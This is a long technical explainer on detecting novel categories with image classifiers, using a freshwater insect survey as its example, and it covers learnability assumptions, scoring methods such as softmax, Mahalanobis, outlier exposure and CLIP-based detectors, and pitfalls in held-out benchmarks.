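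The first assumption, **disjoint supports**, fails if even one unlisted insect produces the same image as a listed one, so no number of clearly different insects can confirm it. The Finnish lake survey gives a particular reason to doubt it, because it treats a caddisfly family and a genus within that family as separate categories. If a survey listed the family but not the genus, some specimens of the genus could look exactly like specimens listed under the family. Even where photographs do differ, the network may discard the difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, for example, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats.

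It is more useful to assume a **minimum distance** τ between known and unknown images. The cautious learner can then accept everything within τ of a training photograph. Garov and Chaudhuri calculate how many photographs this takes by dividing the space into cells small enough for one photograph to cover. With n features, and known images spread over a distance of at most R, the number of cells M is less than (2√n × R/τ)^n, and (M/ε) × log(M/ε) photographs are enough, where ε is the tolerance. If R is ten times τ and ε is 5%, the formula gives about 2,400 photographs for one feature, 155,000 for two, and 10^21 for ten. Common networks produce hundreds of features. Real images probably fill only a small part of the space and would need fewer photographs, but how many fewer would also have to be established.

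The assurer also has to know τ. Photographs of some unlisted species would help, because the smallest distance from any of them to a listed insect is an upper limit on τ, but the next species may be closer. The assumption is much more believable for twigs and bits of leaf than for an unlisted mayfly, so the survey might claim a guarantee for debris but not for insects. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that detection is learnable when novel images clearly differ from known ones in both meaning and style. They prove it for a detector that raises an alarm when the nearest training images are too far away, provided that the feature space is bounded and closed and the known categories are learnable. They call it an open question whether detection is feasible when the two kinds of image are similar.

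**Smooth densities** are meant for that harder case. A density measures how concentrated images are around a point. It is smooth if its values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most C × r^γ, for constants C and γ that the learner must know in advance. If the novel images have a smooth density, it is zero wherever known images can appear and must therefore be small nearby, so the learner can accept a little space around each training image and miss few novel images. If the known images have the smooth density instead, they must become sparse near the novel ones, so the learner can raise an alarm wherever known images are sparse.

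An assurer can't check this either. The density can have a narrow spike between the photographs sampled, and for novel images there are no photographs at all. Digital images strictly have no density, because pixel values are whole numbers. The constants also depend on how the features are measured. If someone compresses part of a feature's scale to a tenth of its length, the density there rises tenfold although the insects are the same. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) uses changes of coordinates like this to argue that density values reveal less about anomalies than people had thought, even when they are estimated without error. In practice, the estimates also contain errors. Generative models, which learn to estimate the density of their training images, have given *higher* densities to images from elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues attribute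 this to poor estimates.

A set is **convex** if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region of known images is assumed to be convex, the cautious learner accepts the *convex hull* of its training images, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This fails when known images concentrate on the edge of their region. If nearly all of them lie on a circle, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so almost every new known image falls outside and raises a false alarm. If known images have a density, none of them lie exactly on the edge, and the hull covers nearly all of them once the sample is large enough. But they can still be concentrated arbitrarily close to the edge, so no one can say in advance how many training images are needed.

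With many features, images usually seem to lie near the edge of the data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took a network with 512 features and checked how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. An image outside the hull on 30 features is also outside it on all 512, so the cautious learner would raise a false alarm for at least 99% of known images. Using only 10 features would reduce that to about 10%, but the other 502 may be needed to distinguish an unlisted species from a listed one.

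Known images may not fall far outside the convex hull of the training set. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports a gap of about 27% of the hull's diameter for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. An assurer could widen the hull until it contains most known images, but the guarantee against misses would then depend on novel images lying beyond the added margin, which is the minimum-distance assumption again. Convexity is also an odd assumption for insects, since the region has to cover all the known categories together. An unlisted species whose features fall halfway between those of a listed mayfly and a listed stonefly would violate it.

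### The reply that real data are kinder

None of these theorems implies that detectors fail. They are all compatible with Tan and colleagues' AUROC of 96% on unlisted moths. The theorems describe the worst case in a list of possible worlds, as if an opponent who knew the training procedure had chosen the insects. In a real lake survey, nobody hides an unlisted species in a gap 1/100,000 wide to defeat the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, and because the cases people meet are closer to the average case than to the worst.

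Fang and colleagues give a precise condition for more favorable data. Mix known and novel images half and half, and suppose that the density of the mixture lies between 1/b and b throughout a region of finite size. A gap of width 1/100,000 can then contain at most 2b/100,000 of the novel images, so with b = 2, a learner that ignores the gap gets at most 0.004% of them wrong. If some rule in the family also makes no errors, and the family isn't too flexible, detection is learnable. The excess risk shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of photographs, so halving it takes slightly more than four times as many photographs.

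This rules out the awkward worlds and may well be nearly true of many datasets. But b depends on the novel images as much as the known ones, so we can't confirm any particular value of b from the survey's labelled photographs, and adding more photographs of listed species wouldn't help. Fang and colleagues also consider a learner with only finitely many candidates for the known distribution, which makes the known half of the problem comparatively easy. Detection is still learnable only if, for each candidate, a single rule is nearly the best for every novel distribution that might accompany it.

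The argument from average cases is less developed. Garov and Chaudhuri offer it as a hypothesis for future work and say that their positive results don't explain why detectors succeed across so many applications. Averaging also requires a probability for each unlisted species that might turn up in the net. Benchmarks don't provide these probabilities, because researchers chose the novel categories for convenience or difficulty rather than drawing them at random from the animals a Finnish lake will produce next year. Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest giving the detector a batch of unlabelled images from actual use, which would at least include some of the novel ones.

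## Building a detector for novel categories

No theorem identifies a detector that works on every insect absent from training, so builders choose a novelty score that has worked on similar problems and then measure its performance on their own. The scores differ mainly in their source of information, which can be the classifier's outputs, its internal features, extra training pictures, or a second model that links pictures with words.

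### Scores from the outputs

The simplest score needs only the largest softmax share:

novelty score = 1 − max p_c

An image that is 94% mayfly scores 0.06. Softmax discards the height of the raw scores, however, and the *energy score* keeps it:

novelty score = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

An image with raw class scores of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy score of −4.07, while one with raw scores of 14, 11 and 10 has an energy score of −14.07. Higher energy indicates greater novelty, so the first image counts as much more novel, although the softmax probabilities are identical. Both the energy score and the highest softmax probability can be computed from a finished classifier without its training images.

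*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that output scores measure doubt about which listed name to give, rather than doubt about whether any listed name fits. A classifier can be unsure about a known image because it shows several listed objects, as many ImageNet photographs do. When only these photographs served as the known images, output scores had an AUROC of about 60%. A classifier can also confidently name a novel image. On pictures of striped textures, output scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks, they missed over 60% of novel images on average, at thresholds that accepted 95% of known ones.

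The insect survey would have both problems. A damaged specimen that could be either of two listed mayflies would have its shares split between them and raise a false alarm. An unlisted species that closely resembles one of them would get a high share for that mayfly and go undetected.

### Scores from internal features

Other scores use the features, before the last layer turns them into category scores. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, the builder computes the average features μ_c of each known category and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. An image with features h then gets:

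novelty score = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

If the features vary independently, this is the sum of the features' squared deviations from the nearest category's average, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. A small deviation therefore adds a lot to the sum if the feature hardly varies.

Suppose a classifier has two features, a and b. Its raw score for "mayfly" is a, its raw score for "caddisfly" is −a, and it ignores b. Mayflies average a = 3 and caddisflies average a = −3. Both average b = 0, and the standard deviations are 1 for a and 0.5 for b. An unlisted beetle produces a = 3 and b = 4. If the features follow bell curves, 5% of listed insects would cross each threshold below.

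| | Beetle | Alarm if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 99.8% | below 94% | No alarm |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | 64 | above 6 | Alarm |

The last layer can't distinguish the beetle from a perfect mayfly, and the energy score would miss it too. Softmax and distance disagree in the opposite direction for a blurred mayfly with a = 1 and b = 0. Its softmax share of 88% raises a false alarm, but its squared distance is only 4.

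*Nearest-neighbour* scores use the distance from h to the k-th closest training image instead. They don't require each category to form a single cluster around its average, which helps if a category contains insects of several shapes. But the system has to store the training features and search them for every new image.

Distance works well in the toy example partly because there are only two features. Suppose the network has 768 features, a common number, and the beetle is unusual only on b. Each feature adds about 1 to a listed insect's squared distance, so the 5% threshold rises to about 834. The beetle's squared distance averages about 831, so the detector misses slightly more than half of such beetles.

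*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found the same difficulty in real networks. When the experimenters used the novel images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions that helped detect one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a builder can't select them in advance.

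The other failure is overlap, as when a network gives dogs the same features as cats. To estimate how much error overlap causes, the paper trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel images, an advantage that no real detector has. On the harder sets even this classifier made many errors, which the paper calls irreducible. (A curved boundary might separate the images better than a flat one, so the figure is an estimate and not a strict lower limit.)

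### Training with pictures of other things

A builder can also change the classifier itself. In *outlier exposure*, training includes pictures of objects from outside the list, and the network learns to give them equal shares in every category:

loss = average of −log p_y over known images + λ × average of −(1/K) × [log p_1 + … + log p_K] over outliers

Here p_y is the share of the correct name and λ sets how much the outliers count.

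Training a detector on photographs of other species suits insect surveys, because collections hold photographs of many species that a given survey doesn't list. Tan and colleagues tested this on Central American moths. When their network trained only on listed species, it detected unlisted local species with an AUROC of 92.9%. Adding photographs of other species, and penalizing the network for assigning them a high probability of being the listed species they most resembled, raised the AUROC to 94.9%.

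The rest of the method adds three components. Each listed species gets an extra output that competes with its name. The system also stores the average features of each auxiliary species, and treats a new moth as more likely to be novel if it is closer to one of those averages than to its supposed species. Finally, a separate biological model checks whether the name is plausible. Together these additions raised the AUROC to 95.8%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the first step. Using each photograph's location improved results slightly further on this test, but raised the false positive rate on moths from a different source, the Panamanian island.

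Outlier exposure can make a network less accurate on known objects when conditions change, which a test of novelty detection doesn't measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outliers and one without. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of novel images, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on known objects under changed conditions by more than 10%. A network that has learned to be unsure about unusual pictures may well become unsure about a mayfly in stronger ethanol. Tan and colleagues' full method slightly improved the naming of listed species, but they measured this on ordinary test photographs.

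### Comparing an image with names

A *vision-language model* such as CLIP learns from pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a mayfly", and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and phrase belong together. A builder can then make a detector from a list of category names alone. The simplest version, *maximum concept matching*, finds the name that best matches the image and flags the image if that match is poor.

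A later method, NegLabel, also uses names from outside the list. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe how it searches a large vocabulary for words far in meaning from the listed names. If s_i is the similarity between the image and name i, the score is:

novelty score = Σ_other exp(s_i) / [Σ_listed exp(s_i) + Σ_other exp(s_i)]

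The denominator now includes names that are not on the list, so the detector is pushed less strongly than an ordinary classifier to assign every image to a known category. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors based on CLIP do clearly better on ImageNet than older ones that use images alone, with scenes, textures and nature photographs as the novel images. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) adds several rounds of conversation with a multimodal language model and reports an AUROC of 99.6% on images that differ greatly from the known categories.

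Unlisted insects are a much harder case. An unlisted mayfly will match "mayfly" better than it matches words far from it in meaning, such as "violin" or "harbour". Li and colleagues observe that novel images resembling known ones generally tend to match the listed names. To address this, they generate near misses for training. For example, a language model lists the other things in a photograph of a panda, such as bamboo and a railing, and an image generator gradually replaces the panda with them. Tuning CLIP on the resulting images reduced its misses on ImageNet. But an image in which gravel has replaced a mayfly does not look much like an unlisted mayfly.

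The survey could instead add the names of unlisted species from a regional checklist. This would help only where the model has learned what those names look like, and undescribed species have no names to add. Chiranjeevi and colleagues note that vision-language models are still biased towards a closed list, because each query contains a limited set of names. These models can also perform poorly on unusual images. On an almond task in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million industrial images, three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialized ones.

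Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, give a condition under which name matching fails. It depends on how much higher known images score than novel ones on average, where an image's score is its best match with any listed name. If this gap is large compared with the spread of the scores, some threshold separates most known images from most novel ones. If it is small, any threshold guaranteed to accept the known images also accepts novel ones at nearly the same rate.

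They also show that detection can get worse as the list grows. The score uses an image's best match to any name on the list, so adding a name can raise that match but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate on the remaining novel images can therefore only stay the same or rise. A survey that adds species each year would need to reset its threshold every year. A builder who has tuned the model to the original list has a further reason to retest it, because Zhu and colleagues found that tuned models are much worse at detecting novelty when the list or the style of the pictures changes.

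### Boxes around the activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) takes an approach from program analysis. The builder runs the training images through the trained network and records the *activations*, the numbers produced by the units of a chosen layer near the output. For each category, a monitor stores the lowest and highest value that each unit reached on correctly classified images. Together these ranges form a box. When the network labels a new image "mayfly", the monitor raises an alarm if any activation lies outside its range in the mayfly box.

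Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with two units. Suppose five mayfly images produced the activations (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). The box around them runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first unit and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. A new image at (0.9, 0.9) is far from all five mayfly images but inside the box, so the monitor raises no alarm.

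Henzinger and colleagues reduce this empty space by clustering the recorded activations and drawing a box around each cluster. In this example, one box would hold the first two mayflies and the other would hold the last three, and the new image would fall outside both. If we divide the original box into 25 equal cells, the two small boxes touch only seven of them.

The monitor provably never raises an alarm on an image used to build the boxes, because each box spans the lowest to the highest recorded values. The proof covers only those recorded activations. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect novel objects, which can produce activations inside a box, as the image at (0.9, 0.9) did. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running another detector in parallel.

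They also prove that an alarm always means the name is wrong once the boxes have *converged*, meaning that no further image of a known category would enlarge them. No finite set of photographs can establish convergence. If a builder makes one box for a category from n photographs that were not used to train the network, a new specimen of that category has a chance of at most 2/(n + 1) of setting a new high or low on a given unit. With 768 units, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1,536/(n + 1), and bringing that limit down to 5% takes more than 30,000 photographs. Units often vary together, so fewer may be enough in practice.

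Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on digits, clothing, small photographs and traffic signs, using small networks trained on only some of the categories. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image and did especially well compared with softmax thresholds when the network knew few categories. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training pictures per category, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so they enlarged every box by 10%. A rare listed insect might have only a dozen photographs. Its boxes would be far too small, and the monitor would raise false alarms on the rare species that surveyors most want to count.

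Wu and colleagues add boxes built from images that the network misclassified. If an activation pattern lies both in a box built from correct answers and in one built from errors, the monitor returns "uncertain". In the survey, this could flag confusion between listed species, which boxes built only from correct answers cannot do.

### Missing familiar features

Real detectors may seldom work like the toy one, which flagged the beetle for having something that mayflies lack. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that real detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Training rewards a network for learning features that tell the listed species apart. If an unlisted insect has an organ that none of those species has, the network may have no feature that responds to it. Any alarm would then come from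 what the insect lacks, such as a mayfly's tail filaments.

The idea comes from research closely related to the insect survey. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) cites as its motivation a project that sorts stream invertebrates into 54 categories with about 90% accuracy.

If the hypothesis is right, a detector should miss an unlisted species that has all the familiar features of a mayfly plus a new one, and it might wrongly flag a listed mayfly whose tail is hidden. The existing evidence is mostly indirect. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits had more trouble detecting characters from other alphabets than detecting noise, presumably because the characters share strokes with digits. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks'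 tendency to mistake novel categories for very similar known ones with high confidence. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler one, that similar things are hard to separate.

Some of the missing information may still be inside the network. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the last layer gives some features very small weights, which removes information that could reveal a novel object. Feature b in the toy example, which has a weight of zero, is an extreme case. The COSTARR detector uses the features both before and after weighting, and it did significantly better than earlier methods on several kinds of network. But it can't recover features the network never computed. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) makes this point about anomaly detectors, which consistently miss anomalies whose new features the pretrained network doesn't capture.

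### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* concludes from these failures that feature and output scores in general do not measure whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data, which is what an assurer wants to know. Feature scores measure whether the image's features are unusual, and output scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain which label to assign. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks does not need to learn what separates a dog from a truck, so an assurer cannot rely on any formula applied to its features or outputs to tell them apart.

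The paper tests several popular fixes. Adding a feature score to an output score helped with some networks and datasets, but not consistently. Detection improved slowly as networks grew, and even the largest one tested, trained on pictures from across the internet, had more than 5% error from overlap on a hard test. (The title of *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a more optimistic view of size.) Bayesian methods measure how much plausible versions of a network disagree. That disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, although unlisted species don't become rarer, and in the paper's experiment adding data made detection worse.

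Modelling the known images directly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each image is a single number, with known images in a bell curve around 0 and novel ones in a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the known images, −2 and +2 are equally unusual, though novel images are much more common at +2. Its AUROC is about 86%. Under a badly wrong model centred far to the left, images are more unusual the further right they are, and the AUROC is 92%. Detection depends on the ratio p_novel/p_known, and a model of known images gives only the denominator.

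This criticism seems right about what the scores can guarantee, but it is weaker as a reason not to use them. A method that estimated p_novel/p_known instead would also depend on assumptions about novel images. And a proxy can be useful if people have measured how well it works. A smoke alarm detects smoke rather than fire, which is acceptable because most dangerous fires produce smoke. Tan and colleagues trained a network only on listed moths, and its AUROC of 92.9% is evidence that unusual features often accompany unlisted species.

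The comparison with smoke also shows the limits of this defence, because the link between unusual features and novelty varies from one unlisted species to the next. The link may be absent for a close relative of a listed mayfly. A measured detection rate therefore applies to the species in the test and to others like them.

### What performs best, and when

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compares twelve detectors on three ImageNet networks. The paper's own score measures how much an image would add to the diversity of each category's training features, and weights the results by softmax shares. The table gives miss rates for four of the twelve detectors, averaged over the networks, at thresholds that accept 95% of known images. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain novel categories similar to the known ones, and the other two sets are easier.

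| Detector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 81% | 65% | 41% | 59% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89% | 62% | 41% | 28% |
| RMDS++ (a Mahalanobis variant) | 83% | 50% | 19% | 42% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 76% | 47% | 13% | 30% |

Years of work on such scores have greatly reduced misses on nature photographs, but on SSB-Hard the best detector still misses three quarters of the novel images, only slightly fewer than the simple softmax score does.

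The ranking of detectors also depends on the network and the kind of novelty. Two methods that rescale activations beat the Vendi score on only one of the three networks. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, a recent Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 88.0% on local moths, against 92.7% for a score based on distance to category boundaries. On insects other than moths, the Mahalanobis method was ahead, 97.4% to 96.2%. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise finds that rankings of vision-language detectors don't transfer between datasets and models.

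A large lead on one dataset can disappear on another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) describes a detector that measures how far an image's features would have to move for the classifier to assign a different category, because novel images tend to lie close to the boundaries between categories. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the best version of the detector reached an average AUROC of 97%, against 83% for the next best method. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the best competing method, and it missed 49% of one set of scenes, while an older method missed 29%.

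For insects, the best results so far come from training with photographs of other species. On Tan and colleagues' local moths, three methods that did this reached an AUROC of 95% or more, while no detector in the comparison exceeded 92.9% without such photographs. A builder should expect this advantage only if the species in the photographs resemble the new ones the detector will encounter.

### Choosing a detector that an assessor can check

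The largest softmax probability is worth reporting whatever else the survey uses, because it needs only a threshold and an assessor can recompute it from logged outputs. If a more elaborate detector can't outperform it on freshwater insects, there is little reason to accept the extra complexity.

Feature scores give an assessor more to inspect. A nearest-neighbour alarm can include the closest training photographs, so a taxonomist can quickly see whether they look like the specimen. Stoica and colleagues' calculation also provides an explanation by showing what would have changed the name the classifier gave. However, the stored averages or features become part of the product, and retraining the network makes them obsolete. An assessor should also ask how the builder chose any adjustable settings. Pasarkar and Dieng chose theirs using images of random noise, and acknowledge that noise may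 not represent the images a detector receives in use.

Vision-language models are attractive when labelled photographs are scarce. With such a model, the list of category names needs the same version control as the code, and the builder may not know which species were in the model's original training data.

A box monitor is the easiest to audit because each alarm can be traced to a particular unit whose value fell outside its recorded range. Calling its proof a "guarantee" could lead an assessor to expect more than the proof shows. A *certified bound*, which is a different kind of result, limits a network's output for every input in a stated region.

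For the lake survey, training with other freshwater species looks like the best first choice if the photographs exist. The builder should give the assessor a list of these auxiliary species, since a high detection rate on them would be weak evidence that the detector can catch new ones. The assessor should also see how accurately the retrained classifier names listed insects under changed conditions, such as the stronger ethanol.

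## Testing the detector on categories held back from training

An assessor needs evidence from species that neither the classifier nor the detector was trained on. To get it, builders choose some species they can identify, remove every photograph of them before training starts, then run those photographs through the finished system and count the alarms.

### Running the test

A laboratory with labelled photographs of 160 species might train the classifier to recognise 100 of them, train the detector with 20 others as outliers, use 10 more to choose the detector's settings, and hold back the remaining 30 for the test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public test suite for novelty detectors, requires this kind of separation. In the suite's first version, some outlier categories appeared in both training and testing, which turned the test into ordinary classification of categories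 the network had already learned.

The laboratory also sets aside some photographs of the 100 listed species, using some of these to choose the threshold and the rest to measure false alarms. It then fixes the threshold, runs the test once and reports a detection rate for each held-back species. If it changes the detector after a disappointing result, the 30 held-back species have become tuning data, and the next test needs new species.

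Which species the laboratory holds back can matter more than how many. Vaze and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* that AUROC was 5 to 6 percentage points lower on novel ImageNet categories that were similar to the known ones than on those that were not. Increasing the number of randomly chosen novel categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. For birds, they graded the novel species using 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and called a species "hard" if its attributes closely matched those of a known species. Their detector had an AUROC of 88% on the easy birds and 79% on the hard ones.

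An insect survey could use the family tree to grade its test cases by difficulty. Holding back one mayfly species while its closest relative stays on the list gives a hard case, and holding back all stoneflies gives an easier one. A good result supports a claim about species that are about as distinct from the list as the ones in the test and are photographed in the same way. The result applies to the classifier trained on the shorter list. If the laboratory later adds the 30 held-back species and retrains, it has tested its method of building detectors but not the detector it will use.

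### Near and far novelty

Researchers call novelty *near* when the new categories resemble the known ones and *far* when they don't. For a classifier of lake insects, a mayfly species absent from training is near and a twig is far.

A single detector can perform very differently on different sets of unfamiliar images. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained a network on 5,000 small photographs in ten categories. Their best detector had an AUROC of 98% on pictures of textures and 85% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other everyday objects. It wrongly flagged 11% of known images when set to catch 95% of the textures, and 51% when set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images.

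In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 categories missing from ImageNet's list of 1,000, and reported results for individual categories. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, their best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, a listed category. It also missed 91% of cat-faced spiders (the list has a barn spider) and 84% of doughnuts (the list has a bagel). The fur seal photographs contain enough information to identify most of the animals, since a network trained on a longer list that included fur seals recognized 92% of them.

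A high score on far novelty is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a *sister species*, the closest relative of a listed one. A twig differs from a mayfly in almost every feature, and a detector can use any of them, but a sister species may differ only in its wing veins. Pooling the two hides poor detection of sister species. If a detector catches 99% of 900 twigs and 20% of 100 sister mayflies, its overall detection rate is 91%.

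Good results on near novelty don't guarantee good results on far novelty either. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, and counted a test as failed if the detector missed more than 10% of the images. Three feature-based methods that did well on NINCO each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image. A survey should check what happens when the camera is blocked or the specimen cell is empty.

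### Flaws in the test images

A test photograph meant to show a novel object may also contain a known one. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet detectors. ImageNet categories appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and in 25.6% of those from Textures. Sometimes ImageNet included the same category under another name, as with "hayfield" and "hay". In other cases, an object from an ImageNet category happened to be in the picture, such as oranges behind a flying fox. A strong network recognized the oranges, which the test counted as a failure to detect novelty. A weaker network labeled the picture a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the test counted this as a successful detection.

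The problem affects SSB-Hard, the difficult ImageNet test from Vaze and colleagues, where 41.6% of the inspected images showed listed objects. Even if the detector that missed 76% of SSB-Hard in Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison accepted every contaminated image, it would still have missed about 59% of the others. Insect surveys can have the same flaw without any stray objects. A specimen that an expert could identify only to family may belong to a listed genus, and naming that genus would then be correct.

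Pretraining can also spoil the test, so Open-Insect removed species that a backbone had already seen. For their bird test, Vaze and colleagues avoided networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same birds, and started from one pretrained on unlabelled pictures of places. The size of the effect is uncertain. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear extra benefit for novel categories that were in the pretraining data, and the network that missed the fur seals had been pretrained on the longer list. It is still safer to exclude such categories, or at least to report them separately.

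A test can also be too easy because of the known images it uses. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's listed categories to the known group. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near novelty, and the AUROC of the detector that uses the largest softmax share fell from 76% to 61%. The detectors were flagging pictures of listed categories because the conditions had changed. The survey's known group should therefore include listed insects photographed in the stronger ethanol.

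### Detectors that recognize the dataset

Many detectors have adjustable settings, which builders often choose using novel images. A common precaution is to tune on half of the images and report the score on the other half. This prevents the detector from memorizing the test images, but the two halves usually share a camera, a subject and a style, so the detector can still learn to recognize the dataset.

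Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector's AUROC depends on having been fitted on images from the test dataset. For each target set of novel images, they fitted one detector on half of that set and another on halves of all the other sets. Both detectors used the same known images and were scored on the half of the target set that neither was fitted on. The difference between their AUROCs measures this dependence. They ran the comparison on 11 ImageNet networks with five novel sets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures with six novel sets.

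| What the builder fits | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant, on a designated validation set | 89.4% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 13 weights on summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| One weight for each network feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

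On ImageNet, fitting a weight for each feature appeared to add 9.8 points, but it added only 2.5 on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, it appeared to add 13.7 points but actually made the detector 6.1 points worse than one with no fitting.

This is probably because each dataset occupies its own part of the feature space. If most of the texture pictures land near the category "honeycomb", a detector can do well on them by flagging images near "honeycomb", which doesn't help it detect unfamiliar plants. To test this explanation, Lee and Kang gave detectors an image's distances to all the known categories. One version kept the distances in a fixed order, so the detector could tell which category was close. The other sorted the same distances by size, which hid that information. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8.

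They also derive a formula for the loss. Let Δ be the displacement from the average known image to the average image in the new dataset, measured relative to the spread of the features. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the datasets used for fitting. A linear detector fitted on the new dataset looks along Δ and gets its full length as separation. One fitted on the other datasets looks in their direction and gets only the part of Δ that lies along it:

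lost separation = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

If Δ has length 2 and the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a detector fitted on the new dataset has an AUROC of 92%. Detectors that could identify which known category was close had an average cosine of about 0.42, which would give an AUROC of 72% on a dataset they weren't fitted on. For detectors that couldn't, the average cosine was 0.91, which would give 90%. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

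Training with outliers carries a similar risk. Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure raised average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% on six novel sets with CIFAR-10 as the known images. In larger tests of new categories, outlier exposure lowered the average from 84.1% to 80.8% when the outliers were scenes, and to 71.1% when they were a large collection of web photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to outliers that resembled the test images.

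Palechor and colleagues trained networks to reject some ImageNet categories, then tested them on new images from those categories and on images from categories absent from training. The networks were good at rejecting the first group but much worse at rejecting the second. When the known categories were dogs and the unseen ones were not animals, this outlier training raised the share of known images classified correctly from 55% to 67%, at a threshold that accepted 10% of novel images. When known and novel categories came from the same broad groups, the share rose only from 54% to 57%.

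These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that photographs of other moths help, but they mean that a freshwater survey should hold back whole genera or families, and where possible whole collections, to see how much of the benefit remains. Choosing a single constant on separate validation species appears safe. A detector with hundreds of fitted weights needs a test on groups that weren't used to fit it, because one fitted on many unlisted beetles may only have learned to recognize beetles.

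### Why the rankings keep changing

OpenOOD v1.5 covers about 40 methods and finds that none is best overall. The table shows AUROC for four of these methods on convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
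| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH (removes many activations before scoring) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the best of the four on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The highest ImageNet score on near novelty, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with a training method that alters the pictures. Zhang and colleagues observe that progress has been slower on near novelty than on far. Part of the gap between near and far on ImageNet comes from how they grouped the datasets, because they called a dataset "near" if detectors did badly on it.

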